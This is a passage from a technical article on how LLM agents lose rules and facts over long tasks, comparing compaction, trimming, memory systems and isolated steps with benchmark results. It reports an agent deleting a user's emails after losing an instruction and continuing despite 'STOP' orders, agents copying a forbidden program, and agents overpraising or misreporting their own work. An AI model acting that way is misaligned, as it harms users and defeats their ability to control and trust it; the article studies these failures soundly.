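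Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own replies cause the loss. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. On the pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average score over all tasks rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. Padding the replacement to the length of the original reply made no difference, so the benefit didn't come from a shorter context. Scores rose by 22 points for software commands and fell by 13 for Python functions, perhaps because an earlier draft of a function is often worth keeping.

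This is a much smaller recovery than the one Laban and colleagues got from a single list. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that removing old replies isn't enough, and that having the requirements in one place also helps. The same may hold when a model has to look up documents to answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that consolidating the conversation fully restored accuracy with some retrieval methods but not others.

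### How compaction works

The Decoder passes on the researchers' advice for a conversation that has gone wrong, which is to have the model summarise all the requests and then start a new chat from the summary. Compaction automates this for agents, with the difference that the summary must also cover the agent's own work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the procedure in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent:

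1. After every turn, the software compares the number of tokens in the context with a threshold. Most products set it at 90% to 95% of the window.
2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the software asks the model for a summary. The prompt lists what to include: finished work, current work, the files involved, the next steps, technical decisions with their reasons, and any "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
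3. The software opens a new context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. It drops the rest, including the user's first message.
4. When the new context reaches the threshold, the model writes another summary, working from a text that begins with the previous one.

Some products also carry over the latest turns or the current files word for word.

Suppose the invoice agent's compaction threshold is 60,000 tokens, which it reaches after invoice 38. If the new context starts with a 2,000-token summary and 4,000 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, the next compaction comes after invoice 74. The context never grows beyond 61,000 tokens, half of what it would have reached without compaction. But the 5,000-euro rule was in the user's first message, so at invoice 75 it is still in the agent's context only if both summaries included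 it.

Trimming deletes parts of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. It usually removes old tool results, which take up the most room. In Salle and colleagues' version, the software keeps the last turn and the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output, and replaces older output with a short note that the content was cleared. The model writes nothing, so trimming takes almost no compute and can't introduce an error. It would suit the invoice agent quite well. The rule, the totals and the supplier list would stay in the context, and the agent could reopen any invoice whose text had been cleared. But the agent's own messages would also stay, including the wrong total from step 12, and they would keep accumulating. For this reason, Salle and colleagues combine trimming with summaries.

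### Seven methods on the same searches

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods on the search tasks in which agents had given up so often. Three methods write summaries, one when the context reaches a set length (32,000 tokens on BrowseComp), one after every ten turns, and one when at least half of the last ten turns show the agent struggling. Two others only delete search results. One deletes all but the last result when the context reaches the set length, and the other always keeps only the results of the last three turns. The sixth method combines this three-turn limit with summaries. The seventh hands subtasks to helper agents, which have their own contexts and return only a short result.

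| Method | Qwen3.5: right | Qwen3.5: no answer | Qwen3.5: tool calls | GLM-4.7: right | GLM-4.7: no answer | GLM-4.7: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 0% | 22 | 33.8% | 0% | 28 |
| Summary at set length | 46.6% | 38.0% | 58 | 49.0% | 41.6% | 63 |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 38.4% | 54 | 44.0% | 48.8% | 65 |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 37.0% | 53 | 46.8% | 43.4% | 59 |
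| Delete all results but the last | 44.6% | 17.0% | 41 | 46.0% | 10.2% | 46 |
| Keep results of last three turns | 43.8% | 4.2% | 41 | 42.0% | 5.8% | 50 |
| Keep last three and summarise | 48.2% | 17.6% | 47 | 44.6% | 12.8% | 50 |
| Isolated subtasks | 54.0% | 30.4% | 57 | 44.0% | 42.6% | 66 |

Every method beat keeping the full history on BrowseComp. Isolating subtasks worked best for Qwen3.5, and summarising at a set length worked best for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' skill as agents, because the main agent has to decide when to hand over a subtask and what to ask for. Averaged over all three sets of questions, isolation was still the best method for Qwen3.5 but was the worst of the seven for GLM-4.7. The gains were often smaller on the other two sets. On xbench-DeepSearch, for instance, summarising at a set length raised accuracy by less than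 two points for either model.

The methods seem to work by making the agent search for longer. Qwen3.5 made more than twice as many tool calls per question with summaries as with its full history. Xia and colleagues therefore describe all seven methods as ways to spend more effort on a question. A shorter context contains fewer traces of failed searches, so the agent keeps looking when it would otherwise have stopped.

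The way the runs ended supports this. Summarising at a set length cut the share of Qwen3.5's runs that ended in giving up or a doubtful wrong answer from 53.4% to 2.4%. Of those 51 points, 38 became runs with no answer and about 12 became right answers. Confident wrong answers hardly changed, going from 11.6% to 13.0%, and for GLM-4.7 they stayed at 8.0%. The summaries kept the agents searching, and in roughly a quarter of the extra cases the search succeeded. They evidently didn't make the agents much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

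With summaries at 32,000 tokens, agents can't usually have run out of context, so most of those that gave no answer must have still been searching when they reached the limit of 100 turns. A higher limit might let some of them find the right answer, but others might keep searching indefinitely at the user's expense. Qwen3.5 already made 124 tool calls per right answer with summaries, up from 62 with its full history. Still, some users are better off with no answer after 100 turns than with a guess after 20.

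Extra tool calls don't always improve accuracy much. When Xia and colleagues lowered the threshold for summaries from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, Qwen3.5's tool calls rose from 42 to 58 per question, but its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. They also tested independent attempts with the full history, running the agent eight times, discarding attempts that ended in giving up or doubt, and taking the most common remaining answer. Qwen3.5 reached 62.3% on BrowseComp this way. At equal numbers of tool calls, the best context method, which they also ran several times, did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents seldom gave up, independent attempts with the full history did as well or better.

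### Is a written summary worth the trouble?

In Xia and colleagues' table, plain deletion comes within a few points of summaries and needs fewer tool calls. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found much the same in software repair in *The Complexity Trap*. They compared replacing tool results older than a fixed number of turns with a placeholder against using summaries written by a model. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of the tasks with placeholders and 53.8% with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35.6% and 36.0%, but when thinking was switched on, it did five points better with placeholders than with summaries. Placeholders were always the cheapest option. As Salle and colleagues point out, though, these runs were fairly short, and both methods kept the original task in the context, so neither could lose the task's rules.

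Salle and colleagues tested newer models on much longer projects: reproducing research papers (PaperBench), rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) and training small language models (PostTrainBench). They first varied the threshold for summarising from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4 did so even though it summarised its history 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

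None of the other methods tested beat the model's own summaries, and some lowered scores. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not affect the other two models. Having Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, write the summaries did not measurably lower Claude Opus 4.6's score, but it lowered GPT-5.4's by 16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 20. These figures come from two runs on each of three papers, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain, but they suggest that results from one model are not a safe basis for choosing a method for another.

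Summaries helped a lot on BrowseComp but little in Salle and colleagues' tests, and differences in the experiments may explain why. Salle and colleagues never tested a context as short as 32,000 tokens, and they didn't compare summaries with a complete history. Their PaperBench agents also couldn't give up early, because the software told them to carry on whenever they stopped. If summaries help mainly by keeping an agent working, there was little for them to improve.

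Another explanation is that a coding agent's work is on disk, so an agent that has lost the details of what it wrote can reopen the file. Summaries fail badly when the details exist only in the context and all of them matter. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent that summarised its context with GPT-5 scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. The invoice agent can summarise 38 invoices in one running total, but if the user later asks which pairs of invoices charge for the same delivery, it can't work that out from the total.

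### Rules that disappear from the summary

Instructions about how to work often exist only in the context. In ProgramBench, the first message tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write a program of its own. Salle and colleagues had a model check every summary for these three rules, and its results largely matched a person's separate check of 110 summaries. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary in a run, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

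GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 rules per summary and GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 and never lost all three. GPT-5.3-Codex also summarised far more often than Claude at low thresholds, so it probably supplied more of the late summaries, and this changing mix of models may explain part of the rise in omissions over a run. But some accumulation is hard to avoid, because once a rule is missing from a summary, the next summary can't restore it unless it appears somewhere else.

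The rate of loss also falls after the first summary. If each summary had independently dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, fewer than 3% would have survived ten rounds, but 36% did. Apparently, either a rule that survives one summary is more likely to survive the next, or some models consistently keep more rules than others.

Losing rules during compaction didn't explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that copied the original program started doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause rules to be lost, because a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to restate it.

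They then looked at 44 real programming sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think that models write down what they need to continue, and a model can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. If so, the invoice agent's running total would probably survive, since the next step can't happen without it, but the 5,000-euro rule is much more at risk.

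### The inbox that an agent cleared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) documents that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, by Yue's account, the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting messages and carried on when she wrote "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue reportedly had to end the program on the computer running it. The OECD's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though its summary is AI-generated.

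This explanation is Yue's own, and it is incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another post in which Yue describes removing every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand and wonders whether one remained. A lost instruction could explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued after Yue ordered the agent to stop, unless the software was slow to pass those messages to the model.

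Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under nearly the same instruction, and the software compacted the agent's context at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

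The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%), so the missing instruction is a likely cause. When Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The instruction was in the context in those 13 sessions, so its absence can't be the only cause. Another may be that the summary sometimes described the task as deleting emails, and repeating the instruction didn't remove that description.

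In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long conversations and agent runs. Only 17% survived compaction on average. Survival depended heavily on context length. In one set of agent runs, about 90% of the rules survived when the context had 10,000 tokens, and far fewer when it had 100,000. Most methods kept the rule more often when it came near the end, close to the request for a summary. Marking the rule as important or repeating it helped somewhat, but neither guaranteed that it would survive.

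The 17% figure is far below the 81% in real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues inserted their rules into unrelated conversations, where a rule can look like a stray remark, and mostly used small open models to write the summaries. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described what to build, the kind that summaries keep best. But artificial insertion doesn't fully explain the gap, because when Wang and colleagues tested 126 rules already present in bug reports, no method kept more than 29% of them. The figure for a current product probably depends more on the model and its prompt than on anything a user can do.

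### Keeping the rules out of the summary

When models leave rules out of summaries, software can store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy any standing rule into a list, which the software then attached to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. They tested whether models followed the rules by asking questions with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule. Models chose the permitted answer 54% of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached.

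This takes little compute, and agent runs contain few user messages to read. The method needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn, or an old prohibition will override a newer permission. It also covers only what the user has said, so a constraint the agent discovers, such as that a supplier's invoices include tax twice, is still kept only if the summary includes it.

### Repeated rewriting

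A summary can also preserve errors. If the invoice agent compacts its context after invoice 38, the summary gives a total that is 630 euros too high and omits the individual amounts that would reveal the mistake. Gemini's search for the Tea lasted so long partly because the false goal had got into the summaries. Compaction removes most traces of a mistake, which might reduce self-conditioning, but it also presents the mistake's result as fact. Neither Salle and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues planted false values to see how often a summary corrects them, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

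A model that repeatedly rewrites the same text may also discard most of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a system that collected useful strategies as it worked through tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. After each task, a model rewrote the whole collection. By step 60 the collection had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut it to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

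This is a single case, and the collection carried lessons from one task to the next, whereas compaction carries the state of one task. The mechanism could still be the same, because each rewrite gives the model another chance to shorten the text drastically, and one bad rewrite destroys what all the earlier ones had kept. Even at their best, the notes, 18,000 tokens of strategies, raised the score by only three points.

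To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues store the notes as separate numbered items. After each task, the model proposes only new or changed items, and an ordinary program merges them into the collection and removes duplicates, so the model never replaces all the notes at once. Their full system improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over the alternatives, but not all of the gain comes from the itemised notes, because the same model also draws lessons from each attempt in a separate step.

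The same principle would help the invoice agent. A program that adds one supplier to a list can't accidentally drop the other 37, as a model could when rewriting the list at every compaction. This wouldn't protect the running total, because the agent has to replace it each time and no merging method can detect that the new value is wrong.

### Training models to write better summaries

The methods so far change the software around the model, but developers have also begun to train models to condense context. Salle and colleagues list several approaches. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, so a summary that omits a needed detail makes a reward less likely. ReSum trains a separate model to write the summaries, then trains the agent to work from them. MemAgent learns to keep a fixed-length memory as it reads a long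 text, and AgentFold learns to condense parts of its history as it works. SelfCompact doesn't train the model but lets it decide when to summarise, so that it isn't interrupted halfway through a calculation.

Training could well explain some of the differences between models in Salle and colleagues' results. GPT-5.4's scores held up even after 16 or more compactions in a run, while GPT-5.3-Codex's began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

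When a model is trained to summarise its context, the reward affects which details it learns to keep. Rewarding the model for finishing the task encourages it to keep file names, results and next steps. Training encourages it to keep an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" only if the reward penalises deleting without asking.

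## Can external memory keep the facts straight?

A summary takes up space in the context, so the model that writes it has to leave out most of the history. External memory, meaning files, databases or program variables outside the context, has room for all of it. An agent that saves its running total in a file can't lose the total just because the conversation got too long. But a saved fact affects the next step only if it gets back into the context. The three main designs differ in what controls which facts are saved and when they are read: the model doing the task, a separate system that extracts and searches for facts, or ordinary program code.

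### A model that manages its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model decide what to store in external memory and when to retrieve it. The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's working memory and its disk so that programs can use more working memory than the machine has.

MemGPT's context has three parts: fixed instructions, a small notepad that the model changes by calling a function, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the context, one database stores every message automatically and another stores whatever the model chooses to save. With the thresholds that Packer and colleagues give as examples and a 200,000-token window, the folder of 80 long invoices would go like this:

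1. After invoice 23, the context passes 70% of the window, and the software warns the model that it will soon remove old messages.
2. The model can now copy the total, the supplier list and the 5,000-euro rule to its notepad.
3. At invoice 33 the window is full. The software removes about half a window's worth of the oldest messages and updates the summary.
4. If the model later needs something it didn't copy, it has to call a search function, which returns results one page at a time.

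The removed messages stay in the database, but the model has to recognise when to search for them. If the rule is in neither the notepad nor the summary, an invoice for 7,200 euros gives the agent no reason to search for a limit. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "memory blindness". Even if the agent looks up the rule nine times out of ten, in a folder with six large invoices it handles all six correctly in only 53% of runs.

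Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full text. This is good evidence that searching works better than a lossy summary, but not that it works better than keeping the full history in the context window. All five conversations would have fitted in GPT-4's window, since they had about a dozen messages each and Packer and colleagues estimate that it could hold 140 messages.

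In another test, the model had to look up a random code in a list of 140 pairs, then look up the code it found there, and so on. GPT-4 alone scored zero at three levels of nesting, while GPT-4 with MemGPT was unaffected even at four. The list fit in GPT-4's context window, so the benefit came from doing one lookup at a time, not from extra storage. GPT-4 Turbo with MemGPT began to fail at two levels because it stopped looking too soon. Models using MemGPT also often stopped before going through all the results when searching documents.

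### Extracting facts and searching for them

Other memory systems take these decisions away from the model doing the task. In one of them, Mem0, a model picks out the important facts from each exchange, then decides whether to add each one to the store, use it to change or delete an existing entry, or ignore it (*ThinkFlow*, 2026). When the agent needs something, the software typically returns the entries whose meaning is most similar to the request.

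In the invoice task, such a system might store "The total after invoice 12 is 20,370 euros" and replace it after invoice 13. But the extracting model can miss or invent a fact, the update can leave the old total in place, and the search can return the wrong entry. The error from the misread invoice also gets into the store, because the extracting model receives only what the agent wrote.

Benchmarks such as LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about long chat histories, score only the final answer, so they can't show which stage failed. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores extraction, updating and answering separately. It contains synthetic conversations for 20 fictional users, with about 160,000 tokens per user, and lists nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. A longer version adds irrelevant conversations until each history reaches a million tokens.

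| System | Facts stored: 160,000 tokens | 1 million | Correct updates: 160,000 tokens | 1 million | Correct answers: 160,000 tokens | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 82% | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 37% | 55% | 50% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 53% | 16% | 17% | 54% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 3% | 26% | 1% | 53% | 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 35% | 34% |

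External memory doesn't automatically remove the effect of length. Mem0 stored 43% of the facts from the shorter histories but only 3% of the same facts from the longer ones.

Most failed updates were omissions. Systems made a wrong update in about 1% of cases or fewer, but Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show resistance to hallucination, because a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update. Wrong entries were common at the extraction stage, where no system's entries averaged above 62% accuracy, even with the shorter histories. In their final answers, the systems gave wrong or invented information for 15% to 30% of the questions and left out the answer for another 18% to 35%.

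Storing more reduces omissions but lets in more errors. MemOS created about 99,000 entries from the million-token histories, with an average accuracy of 44%. Chen and colleagues also planted false statements that the assistant made and the user never confirmed. MemOS kept 45% of these out of its store with the shorter histories and 29% with the longer ones. Mem0 kept out 88% with the longer histories, but mainly because it stored so little overall.

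Several of the paper's authors work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so MemOS's first place needs independent confirmation. The weaknesses they report in their own company's product are more convincing. They didn't test a model that simply read the whole history, so their results can't show whether any of these memory systems was better than none.

### Outdated entries

A correct entry can become wrong when the fact changes, as the running total does after almost every invoice. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored every version of 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. For questions about the current version, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time. Both versions name the athlete and the question doesn't name a team, so similarity is no basis for preferring the newer one.

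Sorting the best-matching memory entries by date put the current version of a fact first in 92.5% of cases, up from 46.4%. But when Qwen2.5 14B answered from the top five entries without their dates, its accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61% to 68%. When the same entries appeared in reverse order, sorting raised Qwen's accuracy by 14 points, so Qwen was probably biased towards whichever entry came last.

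Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same first entry for every question. One kept the old versions, which could appear further down the list, while the other had overwritten them.

| Store | Qwen2.5, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept | 33% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Old versions overwritten | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

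Since the first entry never differed, the old versions must have caused the errors, and showing the dates eliminated almost all of them. The invoice agent could easily apply this fix by saving each total with its invoice number. The fix works only if the dates are reliable and the latest statement is correct, as was always the case in this comparison. A supplier's email that arrives late and gives an old address would break that assumption.

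With overwriting, the difficulty is recognising that two statements concern the same fact. A common method replaces the stored entry most similar to the new statement, if the two are similar enough. In Murshed's test, this method ranked the current version first 86% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 51% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching short names to a list of full ones, in both the stored statements and the question, raised the 51% to 83%. The invoice agent could similarly treat "Weber" and "Weber Printing Ltd" as different suppliers and ask the same company twice for its tax number.

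Murshed also tested existing systems on 150 of the facts, with Qwen2.5 answering from what they returned. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, correctly marked most old entries as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. Putting the valid entries first raised accuracy from 59% to 89%. Accuracy with Mem0 was 72% for an older release and 63% for a newer one, which no longer included the step that decides between adding and updating.

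ERASE, a research method that Murshed rebuilt from its description, has a model review the five most similar stored entries whenever a new statement arrives. Accuracy was 98% when GLM-4.6 reviewed the entries. When Qwen2.5 reviewed them, it also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts. Removing outdated entries therefore risks deleting correct ones, which the store may have no way to restore.

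### Memory systems compared with the whole history

LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench, another common benchmark, include facts that change, but a later message states each change explicitly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which the user never states the change. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. *STALE* then asks whether the user still cycles to work, requests a maintenance plan for the bike "since" the user rides it every day, and requests a commuting plan for the week. A correct answer to any of these must account for the injury.

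Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.2% of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% when each had the whole history, up to 150,000 tokens, in its context. Five existing memory systems, all running on the much older GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, while GPT-4o-mini without a memory system scored 8.7%.

These figures don't show whether using a memory system is better than giving the model the whole history. Gemini is a far stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so its lead may have nothing to do with memory. GPT-4o-mini's context window was also too small for the histories, so Chao and colleagues removed some of the unrelated conversations but always kept the two relevant ones. That made the task easier for the model without a memory system, and only one of the five memory systems, LightMem, clearly beat it.

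LightMem often gave wrong answers even when its search succeeded. For the direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but 56% of those answers were still wrong. The problem began when the new information arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that makes this judgement more thoroughly. When new information arrives, a model checks related entries, including ones on other subjects that the change might affect, and marks those that no longer hold. Running on GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0%. It rejected the false assumption in questions like the one about bike maintenance 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for Gemini. But on requests like the commuting plan, it scored 32% to 43%, compared with 55% to 71% for Gemini. The approach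 is promising, but it may not work as well elsewhere, because Chao and colleagues designed both the prototype and the test.

On questions from LongMemEval, the models Chroma tested did better when they saw only the relevant parts of a chat history than when they saw all of it. The size of that gain suggests how much an ideal memory could help, but Chroma picked out the relevant parts, and a memory system has to find them itself. A fair test would compare the same current model with the whole history and with a memory system. Without that comparison, a vendor's benchmark score means little, because it depends as much on the model writing the answers as on the memory.

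### Letting a program keep the total

In the third design, the model doesn't manage the task's state at all. For the invoices, a programmer could write a loop like this:

1. The program opens the next invoice and asks the model for the supplier, the amount and the tax number.
2. The model returns these three values in a fixed format.
3. The program flags the invoice if the amount is above 5,000 euros and otherwise adds it to the total.
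4. The program checks the supplier against its list and, if the tax number is missing and nobody has asked for it yet, has the model write to the supplier.

The programmer decides in advance what the program stores and what the model sees at each step, so the model never has to initiate a lookup. The program always applies the rule and adds correctly. Serval's ledger experiment provides direct evidence for this approach, since the counting errors disappeared when a program supplied the correct count before every message.

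The model can still misread 1,290 euros as 1,920, and the program will then add the wrong amount. But because the program stores every amount separately, correcting invoice 12 also corrects the total. A harder limitation is that the programmer has to know in advance what belongs in the state. That is easy for invoices but not for an agent tracking down a software fault, where a detail may turn out to matter only hours later.

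Ye (2025), in *Task Memory Engine*, proposes a more flexible structure for conversations in which the user keeps changing the plan. The software stores the task as a graph of subtasks linked by their dependencies. A model classifies each part of a message as a new subtask, a change or a question. If the user is planning soup and dumplings that both contain celery and then writes "no celery, use mushrooms", the software changes the shared ingredient and updates both recipes. The model answering the user receives only the relevant part of the graph.

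A graph like this would suit dependent subtasks, because a corrected amount could trigger a recalculation of everything based on it. But classifying the user's messages introduces a new source of errors. If the user asks "Wasn't I departing from Boston?" and the model mistakes the question for a request to change the city, the software replaces the correct city with the wrong one. Ye acknowledges that the classification may fail on ambiguous messages.

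The evidence for the method is thin. Ye tested it in four scenarios with 27 user messages in all. The abstract reports 66.7% fewer hallucinations and 83.3% fewer misinterpretations than with an ordinary conversation history, while the main text claims a 100% reduction in both.

### Progress files for programming agents

Programming agents already keep much of their work on disk, so files are a natural place to store the rest of their state. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a system for projects that take many context windows. The first session turns a request, such as one to build a copy of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code. Later sessions start with an empty context, read these files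 and work on one feature at a time. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, reports that Anthropic's team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

The agent still decides what to write in the progress file, so its omissions and misjudgements carry over to the next session. Anthropic later acknowledged that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is mediocre. If an agent wrongly marks a feature as finished, every later session may skip it.

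Empty contexts also fixed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early when it believed it was near its context limit. Compaction alone had not fixed this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the case as an example of software built around a model's weakness that the next model no longer had.

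The later system added a planner and a separate evaluator, which exchanged files with the agent writing the code. Anthropic asked this system and a single agent to build a program for designing video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the larger system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much to make. This was one pair of runs, judged by the engineer who built the larger system. The two systems also differed in much more than their files, so the comparison shows little about how much the files contributed.

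### Checking facts before storing them

A mistake in the context disappears when the session ends unless it is saved to a file, where it can mislead every session that reads it. A good memory would therefore make the invoice agent's error last longer, since each new session would start from a total that is 630 euros too high, with no sign that it is wrong.

*LongHorizon-Harness* addresses this by separating the agent that does the work from the one that checks it. A manager keeps a record of requirements, files produced and facts discovered, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager can't see or change the files. It gives one subtask to an executor, and then an auditor checks what the executor did. The auditor can look at the results but not alter them. The manager marks an entry as completed only if the auditor has found evidence for it, and each entry keeps a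 reference to that evidence. In the invoice task, an auditor that reopened invoice 12 would see 1,290 euros and report the discrepancy before the wrong total entered the record.

With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, this raised the share of tasks completed on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, from 51.8% to 80.7%. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The model and underlying agent software were the same before and after in both comparisons. The paper also reports a rise from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks, but that baseline comes from other researchers' tests, in which the agent performed one action at a time.

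In one WeaveBench task, the agent had to apply heading styles to a document through the word processor's menus. Working alone, it edited the file directly, saw that the headings looked right, and stopped. It scored zero. In the larger system, the executor used the menus and the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89. The auditor's check can't explain the whole difference, because the executor had already chosen the right method.

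The overall gains can't be credited to memory alone either, because the system combines a stored record with audits and fresh contexts, and gives the agent more chances to repair its work. It used 2.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 WeaveBench games, it tripled Qwen's token use but cut Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repairs. Keeping the record took few tokens. The manager used 2% to 8% of the total, and the auditor used 19% to 38%.

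Checking a store after the fact is harder. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its stored memories, available in preview since May 2026. Anthropic explains that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next", and a later review can draw on what the agent has learned since. The review could find that two sessions recorded different totals. But if every session copied the same wrong total, the records would agree, and the mistake could be found only by checking invoice 12. Storing each amount with the name of its source file at least makes that check possible.

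## Does splitting the task into isolated steps solve the problem?

Context isolation means running a subtask in a fresh context and returning only its result. LongHorizon-Harness and Anthropic's system for long programming projects kept facts outside the context partly to allow this. Isolation addresses two of the four candidate causes almost by definition, because the input stays short and the model doesn't see its old mistakes. But it doesn't stop errors from multiplying, and it makes losing information a bigger concern, since a fresh context contains only what the previous step passes on.

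### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took isolation to its extreme. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Models that write out the whole solution in one go usually manage five or six disks and fail completely on larger towers. MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It repeats the same procedure for each move:

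1. The software calls the model in a fresh context that contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
4. The software keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the next call.

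Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and that the model gives the right one with probability p. Each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p/(1 − p). The chance of getting all s steps right is then

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With k = 1, this is the same as the p^n calculation for unrepaired errors. For p = 0.99, the odds that a step is right are 99 to 1 with a single answer (k = 1), about 970,000 to 1 at k = 3, and about 96 million to 1 at k = 4. Over 1,048,575 moves, the expected number of errors is about 1.08 at k = 3, which gives the whole run a 34% chance of success. At k = 4, the expected number is about 0.01 and the chance of success is 99%.

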